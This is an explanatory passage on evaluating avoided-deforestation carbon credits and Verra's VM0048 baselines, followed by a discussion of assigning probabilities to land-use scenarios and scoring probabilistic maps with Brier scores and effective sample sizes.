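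Chance could easily explain the African and Colombian reductions. For the 18 projects with enough data, the baselines implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, only 5.4 million of these (6%) corresponded to real savings in the published version. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their emissions.

### Criticisms and replies

Verra, which runs the Verified Carbon Standard, called both of West's studies "patently unreliable". Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) published the most detailed criticism of the 2023 study, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, and asked for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for Space Intelligence, a mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's standard.

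Their first objection concerns the satellite data. Suppose a dataset detects a share R<sub>d</sub> of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R<sub>f</sub> of standing forest as cleared. If both shares are the same in the project and the control, then

apparent saving = (R<sub>d</sub> − R<sub>f</sub>) × true saving

Mitchard and colleagues estimate the shares at 0.83 and 0.002 in wet tropical forest, so the data would show 83% of the true saving. In the drier parts of Africa, the shares are 0.19 and 0.08, so the data would show only 11% of it.

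The correction for wet forest would raise the share of real credits only from about 6% to just over 7%. The correction for dry forest is much larger, but it multiplies the statistical noise as well as the estimated saving. Dividing the African estimate by 0.11 would mean that the projects saved more forest than was projected to be cleared in their baselines, which suggests that the error rates don't apply uniformly.

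Their objection to the choice of comparison areas is stronger. For one Congolese project in dense rainforest, three of the four areas were mostly savanna and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project lay inside a logging concession, and none of the comparison areas did. The matching also left out distance to roads.

Mitchard and colleagues also tested how well the synthetic controls had tracked clearing before the projects began. The original check allowed a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area, but total clearing at ten sites had been less than that. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed. Removing one step in selecting comparison areas reversed the result at seven sites. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

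These problems make the individual results unreliable, but they don't show that the baselines were right. Mitchard and colleagues also found two calculation errors, including a comparison of the savings with the credits projects had expected instead of the smaller number they received. Correcting both raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, argued that nearly everyone who has studied these projects agrees that most overestimate their effect, and that the dispute is over how much.

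The 2026 analysis by Swinfield and colleagues addresses that question by combining six evaluations of 44 projects. Thales West, who led the disputed studies, is a co-author, and two of those studies are among the six, so the analysis isn't independent. But the other four evaluations use different comparison areas, and three of those four use different satellite data.

Thirty-six of the 44 projects had less clearing than the comparison forest, though the difference was statistically clear at only 12. In total, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided clearing as the evaluations support, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Without the nine largest issuers of credits, the ratio was about 4. Three projects claimed less avoided clearing than they achieved.

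These findings are consistent because clearing rates in the project areas are low. According to *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, 40 projects cut clearing by 47% in their first five years compared with similar forest, but the reduction was small in absolute terms. When little forest is being lost, a project can halve the loss and still claim to have saved several times as much forest as it did.

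Swinfield and colleagues also checked whether global satellite data miss clearing that appears on the projects' own maps. In 36 project areas, the global data showed more clearing than the projects had reported, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. The objection therefore doesn't hold for moist forest, but it could still hold for dry African forest or for the 2023 study, which used a different dataset.

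They then looked for the source of the excess in 17 projects. The reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest. In one Peruvian case, the average travel time was 14 hours in the reference area and 26 in the project. Using the reference areas instead of the matched forest raised the median saving from 0.20% to 0.64% of the forest a year. Using the projects' own maps, which detect less clearing, would lower the saving to 0.35%, but the certified figure was 0.95%. Swinfield and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how developers projected past clearing forward. They stress that this breakdown is very uncertain, partly because they had to infer what the projects' maps would have shown in the reference areas.

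Another common criticism is that outside researchers miss local threats, such as insecure land rights, that led developers to choose a site. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects they studied had claimed 3.9 times the estimated saving. The strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. If a hidden factor were just as strong, 13 of the 23 projects would still have excess claims. That number would fall to 8 if the factor were twice as strong and 6 if it were three times as strong.

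The title slightly overstates the result, because a factor twice as strong as travel time would remove the excess at most of the projects. But nobody has identified such a factor, and it would have to favour the projects at many sites at once. A threat specific to one site, such as a logging concession about to open, could still explain the excess there.

### Sharing out a region's expected clearing

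In November 2023 Verra released a new rule, VM0048, which takes the baseline out of the developer's hands. It separates the amount of clearing from its location, much as CLUE-S does:

1. Independent data providers measure past clearing in a whole state or country over ten years.
2. They take the average as the expected clearing for the next six years. In the Brazilian state of Acre, for example, the years 2011–2020 set the baseline for 2021–2026.
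3. They make a risk map from factors such as past clearing and distance to roads and rivers. Verra requires a benchmark map and at least two alternatives for each region.
4. They use the map to divide the expected clearing among all the forest in the region, and each project receives its share.

Suppose a state is forecast to lose 60,000 hectares of forest in six years. If a project's forest carries 1% of the total risk, its baseline is 600 hectares. If people clear 450, the project can claim the other 150 as avoided loss. A developer can no longer raise the baseline by choosing a more threatened reference area, and the projects' combined baselines can't exceed the state's forecast loss.

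Carbon Pulse's *Verra operationalises flagship REDD+ methodology in first two jurisdictions* (2025) reported that the first final maps, for two Brazilian states, came out in June 2025. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) reported that by April 2026 final maps covered Peru and five states in the Brazilian Amazon, and the first credits were close to being issued. The 97 existing projects have to switch at their next verification once a map has been available for six months. Some applied early enough to avoid switching, and of five Peruvian projects seeking verification, only three were going to use the new maps.

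Calyx Global compared old and new baselines for 15 Brazilian projects and expected about 40% fewer credits on average, with cuts of 90% or more for some. These cuts may still be too small. A project that claims four times what it saves would need a 75% cut, and one that claims 10.7 times would need a 91% cut. The 15 projects may not be typical of those in the earlier evaluations, so this comparison is rough.

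The new rule still depends on stationarity. A ten-year average will be too high wherever clearing is falling, and Calyx Global reports that Verra assumes few regions show a clear decline. That assumption looks doubtful in Brazil, where clearing in 2026 was less than a third of its 2019–2022 average. Swinfield and colleagues cite studies of regions without such schemes where actual clearing differed from this kind of forecast by up to 100%. If errors went equally in both directions, the credits might still be right on average. But governments may be more likely to join when they expect clearing to fall, which would make the baselines too high overall.

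The risk maps treat forests in similar locations as equally threatened, although a well-guarded reserve at the edge of a farming frontier is much safer than the unguarded forest beside it. Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor the clearing in their own projects.

Swinfield and colleagues would drop the advance projection and issue credits only after comparing each project with similar forest over the same years. Project owners would be paid no later, because they already wait until someone has measured the clearing. But they would not know beforehand how many credits a given result would earn, which makes it harder to raise money. West and colleagues add in the 2023 study that someone could damage the comparison forest to make a project look better, and that a long project may outlast any suitable comparison forest.

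## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A projection's conditions may never occur, so a planner comparing two scenario maps might reasonably ask how likely each scenario is. Scenario authors have often declined to assign probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, known as the SRES scenarios, and called them "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The decision not to assign probabilities started a dispute that applies equally to land use.

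### The case for probabilities

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 to scenarios without probabilities. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) summarises his side's argument that people who have to respond to climate change need probabilities to judge risks. On this view, researchers are better equipped than scenario users to estimate those probabilities, even if all such estimates are subjective, and users will supply their own if researchers give none.

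Van Vuuren and Riahi's *Probabilistic scenario analysis* supports the first premise with the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth. Nobody can decide what to do about it without knowing whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

The prediction about users soon came true when Wigley and Raper (2001) gave every SRES scenario the same probability to calculate the likely range of future warming. They were climate scientists, so this doesn't show that laypeople would choose badly, but they used equal weights to fill a gap, without judging how likely each scenario was. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu et al., 2019) later reported that experts did not consider emission scenarios equally likely.

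In 2008, Morgan and Keith added a psychological argument that scenarios without probabilities can narrow people's thinking. People tend to judge an event as more probable if they can easily imagine it, and a detailed storyline is easy to imagine. But every added detail makes a storyline less probable. "Lucknow grows quickly because a new highway attracts factories" can't be more likely than "Lucknow grows quickly". Readers who have read the highway story may also find it harder to think of other ways the city could grow.

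The weakest premise in the case for attaching probabilities to scenarios is that experts will estimate them well. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013), a background note for a workshop, summarises laboratory studies in which people estimated quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time typically contained it only 20% to 40% of the time. Between 1960 and 1980, many forecasters predicted US energy use in 2000, and even those who gave fairly wide ranges missed the actual figure.

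The centre wants forecasters to state wider and better-founded ranges. But the same evidence suggests that experts' probabilities for land use in 2050 would be too confident. Schneider's argument still holds if users' own probabilities would be even worse, but the centre reports no comparison of experts and users.

### The case against

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is likeliest. Emissions depend on social systems, which they consider fundamentally different from physical ones. The outcome depends on choices people have not yet made, and there is no record of how often they choose one way or the other. Assigning a probability without that information would only make an opinion look like a measurement. Defenders of scenarios also argue that using them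 prompts decision-makers to think creatively about possible futures.

The Amazon record supports part of this argument. Clearing rose and fell as governments shelved and revived the plan against deforestation, and a forecaster in 2005 had no data on how often such reversals happen. But forecasters without such data can still use other evidence, such as opinion polls shortly before an election. Schneider also answered that researchers often have to estimate probabilities for physical systems that nobody can measure.

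Grubler and Nakicenovic's position would be weaker if long-range probability forecasts of social quantities, such as population or farmland, had a good record, or if scenarios without probabilities did not widen thinking. Researchers could test the second by giving some planners three unweighted scenarios and others a range with probabilities, then asking each group how much their city might grow.

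A scenario can be left without a probability when its user decides whether it happens. A development authority choosing whether to protect farmland, for example, doesn't need the probability of the "farmland protection" scenario. A builder who wants to buy land there does need it, because protection is a risk the builder doesn't control.

The centre's note mentions another argument, which it calls the only strictly correct one. To the centre's knowledge, the SRES team never used it. A scenario is a single path through many continuous quantities, and any exact path has a probability of zero. Only a range of paths can have a probability above zero, so anyone who wants probabilities should attach them to ranges. Similarly, the chance that all 464,441 cells in Lucknow will match a particular map is practically nil, but a forecaster could estimate the chance that built-up land will cover 350 to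 400 square kilometres in 2030.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compared the scenarios used in climate models with simulations from four integrated assessment models and found that the highest, SSP5-8.5, was unlikely after mid-century. That result concerns carbon dioxide, however, and a world with SSP5's diets and farms but cleaner energy could still have the farmland that SSP5 describes.

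### Choosing a policy before agreeing on the odds

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, look for policies that work without agreed probabilities. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. They suggest starting with the available policies, searching for the futures in which each one does badly, and using probabilities at the end to describe the risks that remain.

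An invented example shows how this can settle a disagreement. A town must decide whether to build a drainage channel in a valley where a suburb may or may not spread. Costs are in millions of rupees and include flood damage:

| Plan | Suburb spreads | Suburb doesn't spread |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Build the channel now | 30 | 30 |
| Reserve the land, build if needed | 35 | 5 |

If p is the chance that the suburb spreads, the expected cost is 100p for doing nothing, 30 for building now and 5 + 30p for reserving the land. Reserving is cheapest for any p between about 7% and 83%. Two experts who put the chance at 20% and 80% can therefore recommend the same plan.

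This approach still requires judgement. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare, and that the plan could fail in a future they leave out. They also accept that ordinary probabilities are more useful for well-understood problems or when there are few ways to hedge. If nobody could reserve the valley, for instance, the town would have to decide whether p is above 30%.

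### Probabilities within a scenario

A compromise is to leave the scenarios without probabilities but estimate probabilities within each one. For example, economic growth over a century is hard to predict, partly because it depends on how far countries open up to one another. Van Vuuren and colleagues argue that the plausible range of growth probably narrows if the forecaster considers only futures with rapid globalisation.

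They applied this to energy emissions by choosing the most important uncertain inputs and setting a range for each under each SRES storyline. They then drew random values from those ranges for 750 runs of their energy model. Without climate policy, emissions over the century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon. Van Vuuren and Riahi report that the results for three of the four storylines overlapped strongly, so very different societies could have similar emissions.

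Engström, Olin and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing uncertainties in global cropland futures using a conditional probabilistic modelling framework*, did the same for farmland under the shared socioeconomic pathways. They linked PLUM, a simple model of world land use, to LPJ-GUESS, a vegetation model that simulated crop yields under different climates.

In the model runs, cropland in 2100 covered between 893 and 2,380 million hectares, from 40% less to 59% more than the roughly 1,500 million hectares of 2005. This range allows for one standard deviation either side of each pathway's average. If the results follow a bell curve, about a third of a pathway's runs could fall outside its own range.

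The range across all the pathways doesn't have a 68% chance of containing the real figure, because the pathways have no probabilities. Engström and colleagues found that differences in the pathways' social and economic conditions were among the main sources of uncertainty. The method therefore leaves a large part of the uncertainty without probabilities, by design.

The team's approach also needs some probabilities about society. According to the description of its dataset, *PLUM global land use v1.2*, the yields for each pathway depend on how likely that pathway is to lead to each level of greenhouse gases. For example, if a pathway has a 70% chance of moderate warming, with yields of 6 tonnes per hectare, and a 30% chance of strong warming, with yields of 5, its average yield is 5.7 tonnes per hectare. Those chances depend partly on future climate policy, and Grubler and Nakicenovic said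 nobody could assign odds to choices of that kind.

### Suitability, share of runs and chance

Land-use maps often show a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, and readers may take it for the chance that the cell will change. It could be any of the following:

- A suitability score ranks cells. In PLUS, for example, it is the share of decision trees that vote for change. The score doesn't depend on how much land the scenario requires, so it stays the same even if demand is zero.
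- A share of runs is how often the cell changes in repeated simulations, as with SLEUTH. It includes only the uncertainty that the modeller varied between those runs.
- A calibrated chance matches what happens. Of all the cells given a 30% chance, about 30% should change.

The share of runs that show a change in a cell can be far from the probability that the change will happen. If all three runs of the Lucknow network for 2030 show buildings on a field, the share is 100%. But when Phapale and Sharma tested that type of network on 2010–2020, only 36% of the changes it simulated were correct. Changes on which all the runs agree may be correct more often, but nothing in the test shows that they are certain.

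A modeller can turn a cell's score into an estimated probability of change by grouping cells with similar scores in a past test and counting how many changed. If 40% of the cells that scored about 0.7 changed, 40% is a reasonable estimate for such cells in the next decade, provided the process and overall amount of change stay the same.

*Revealing Uncertainties in Land Change Modeling Using Probabilities* proposes measures of uncertainty that don't require a later map, and applies them to deforestation in Brazil. The measures use the model's own probabilities to estimate the uncertainty about how many cells will change and which ones. This helps identify places where the model's prediction is unclear. But a model that gives the wrong cells a 99% chance of changing would appear to have little uncertainty, so the measures can't replace a check against real change.

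### What an average of scenarios means

Averaging the maps of several scenarios also produces a number between 0 and 1. It is the chance of change only if the scenarios are equally likely and cover every possibility without overlapping. In general,

P(change) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s) × P(change | s)

where P(s) is the probability of scenario s and P(change | s) is the chance that the cell changes in that scenario. An invented field shows the difference this makes:

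| Scenario | Field becomes built-up? | Weight in a simple average | Forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | Yes | 1/3 | 20% |
| New highway | Yes | 1/3 | 10% |
| Slow growth | No | 1/3 | 50% |
| Anything else | Unknown | 0 | 20% |

The simple average is 67%. With the forecaster's probabilities, the chance is between 30% and 50%, depending on what happens to the field in the futures that no scenario covers.

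The probabilities produced by equal weighting also depend on how the scenarios are grouped. The SRES scenarios belong to four families but six groups, because one family, A1, is split into three groups with different energy technologies. A1 therefore has a probability of 25% if each family gets the same weight and 50% if each group does.

### Eight simulations of a Pyrenean valley

*Evaluating the spatial uncertainty of future land abandonment in a mountain valley* (Houet, Vacquié and Sheeren, 2015) combines model settings and scenarios in one map. It covers Vicdessos, a 176.5-square-kilometre valley in the French Pyrenees where scrub and forest are spreading over abandoned pasture. Its model, trained on maps from 1983 and 2008, simulates the valley in 2080.

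In one scenario, grazing continues as it did between 1983 and 2008. In the other, herders concentrate on the best high pastures and abandon the remote ones. The team ran each scenario four ways, entering drivers such as slope and distance either as exact values or in broad classes, and either keeping the distances fixed or updating them during the run. The exact and broad-class versions gave different predictions about new forest on 354 hectares when distances were fixed, and on 1,219 hectares when they were updated.

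For each scenario, the team then scored every cell from 0, if no run changes it, to 1, if all four runs turn it into forest. A changed cell can have 14 possible combinations of scrub and forest across the runs, which the team ranked and spaced 1/14 apart. Any cell with forest in at least one run ranks above any cell with only scrub.

The score that Houet and colleagues call a relative probability doesn't measure the chance of abandonment. A cell that turns to scrub in all four runs scores 4/14, or 0.29, while a cell that turns to forest in one run and stays unchanged in the other three scores 5/14, or 0.36. The first cell scores lower even though it is abandoned in every run.

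Finally, they assumed that the two scenarios were equally likely, averaged their scores and mapped the difference between them. The difference map is arguably more useful than the average because it shows where the scenarios agree. If both give a cell the same score, changing their weights doesn't change the cell's average. Parts of the Bassiès valley, for example, score high for new forest under both scenarios, so a land manager there can act without deciding which is more likely.

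The two scenarios don't cover every possibility. The first keeps grazing constant, and Houet and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a continuation of the trend, which would mean less grazing. In the mountains of the surrounding department, cow numbers rose by a quarter between 1979 and 2000 while sheep numbers fell by a quarter, and cows can't graze the less accessible slopes. All eight runs also use the same demand for each land cover, so the map leaves out uncertainty about how much pasture herders will abandon. Averaging two scenarios provides no evidence about which will happen, although Houet and colleagues write that combining scenarios reduces the uncertainty about the future. They propose adding other models and giving the scenarios different probabilities in later work.

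### Scoring a probabilistic map

Once the date of a probabilistic map arrives, a researcher can score it with the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ<sub>i</sub> (f<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)²

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the forecast chance that cell i changes, o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if it changed and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cells. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. An invented example has five fields:

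| Field | Forecast chance | Built on? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.88, so the Brier score is 0.176. A yes-or-no map that marked fields 1 and 2 for building would score 0.4, because it would be wrong about fields 2 and 3. Giving every field a 0.4 chance, the share that builders developed, would score 0.24. The forecast beats that baseline by 27%, although in a real test the baseline should use a rate known beforehand.

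Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. If a field has a 30% chance of changing, a forecaster who says 30% will score 0.21 on average. Saying 50% would score 0.25, and saying 0% would score 0.30.

As with percentage agreement, a good score can be misleading where little land changes. In Lucknow, 8.08% of the area changed in the 2010s, so a forecast of no change would score 0.081. Giving every cell an 8.08% chance of change would score 0.074, but would not show where the city would grow.

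Another reason to give each scenario a probability, and to include one for "anything else", is that researchers could then combine the scenario maps and score the result whichever conditions came about.

### Why a million cells are not a million tests

Neighbouring cells often change together, for instance when a developer builds an estate across a hundred of them. Suppose a map gives 10,000 cells a 30% chance each, and 3,600 of them change instead of the expected 3,000. If the cells were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be

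√(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 46

and an excess of 600 would be overwhelming evidence that the forecast was too low. But if the cells form 100 estates of 100 cells, and builders develop each estate completely or not at all, the standard deviation is about 458 cells. An excess of 600 could then easily be chance.

Weaker links between cells matter too. If n cells fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between cells in the same group, they provide about as much evidence as

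n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cells. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 cells count as about 917. Using smaller cells would add almost nothing, because it would only divide the same estates into more pieces.

Nearby cells tend to change together, so researchers can get more independent tests by scoring whole blocks or cells that are far apart. That doesn't help with events that affect the entire city, such as a property crash or a new planning law. If such an event determines most of the growth, one decade in one city is close to a single test, however many cells the map has. Researchers would need forecasts for many cities over several decades to find out whether changes given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time.
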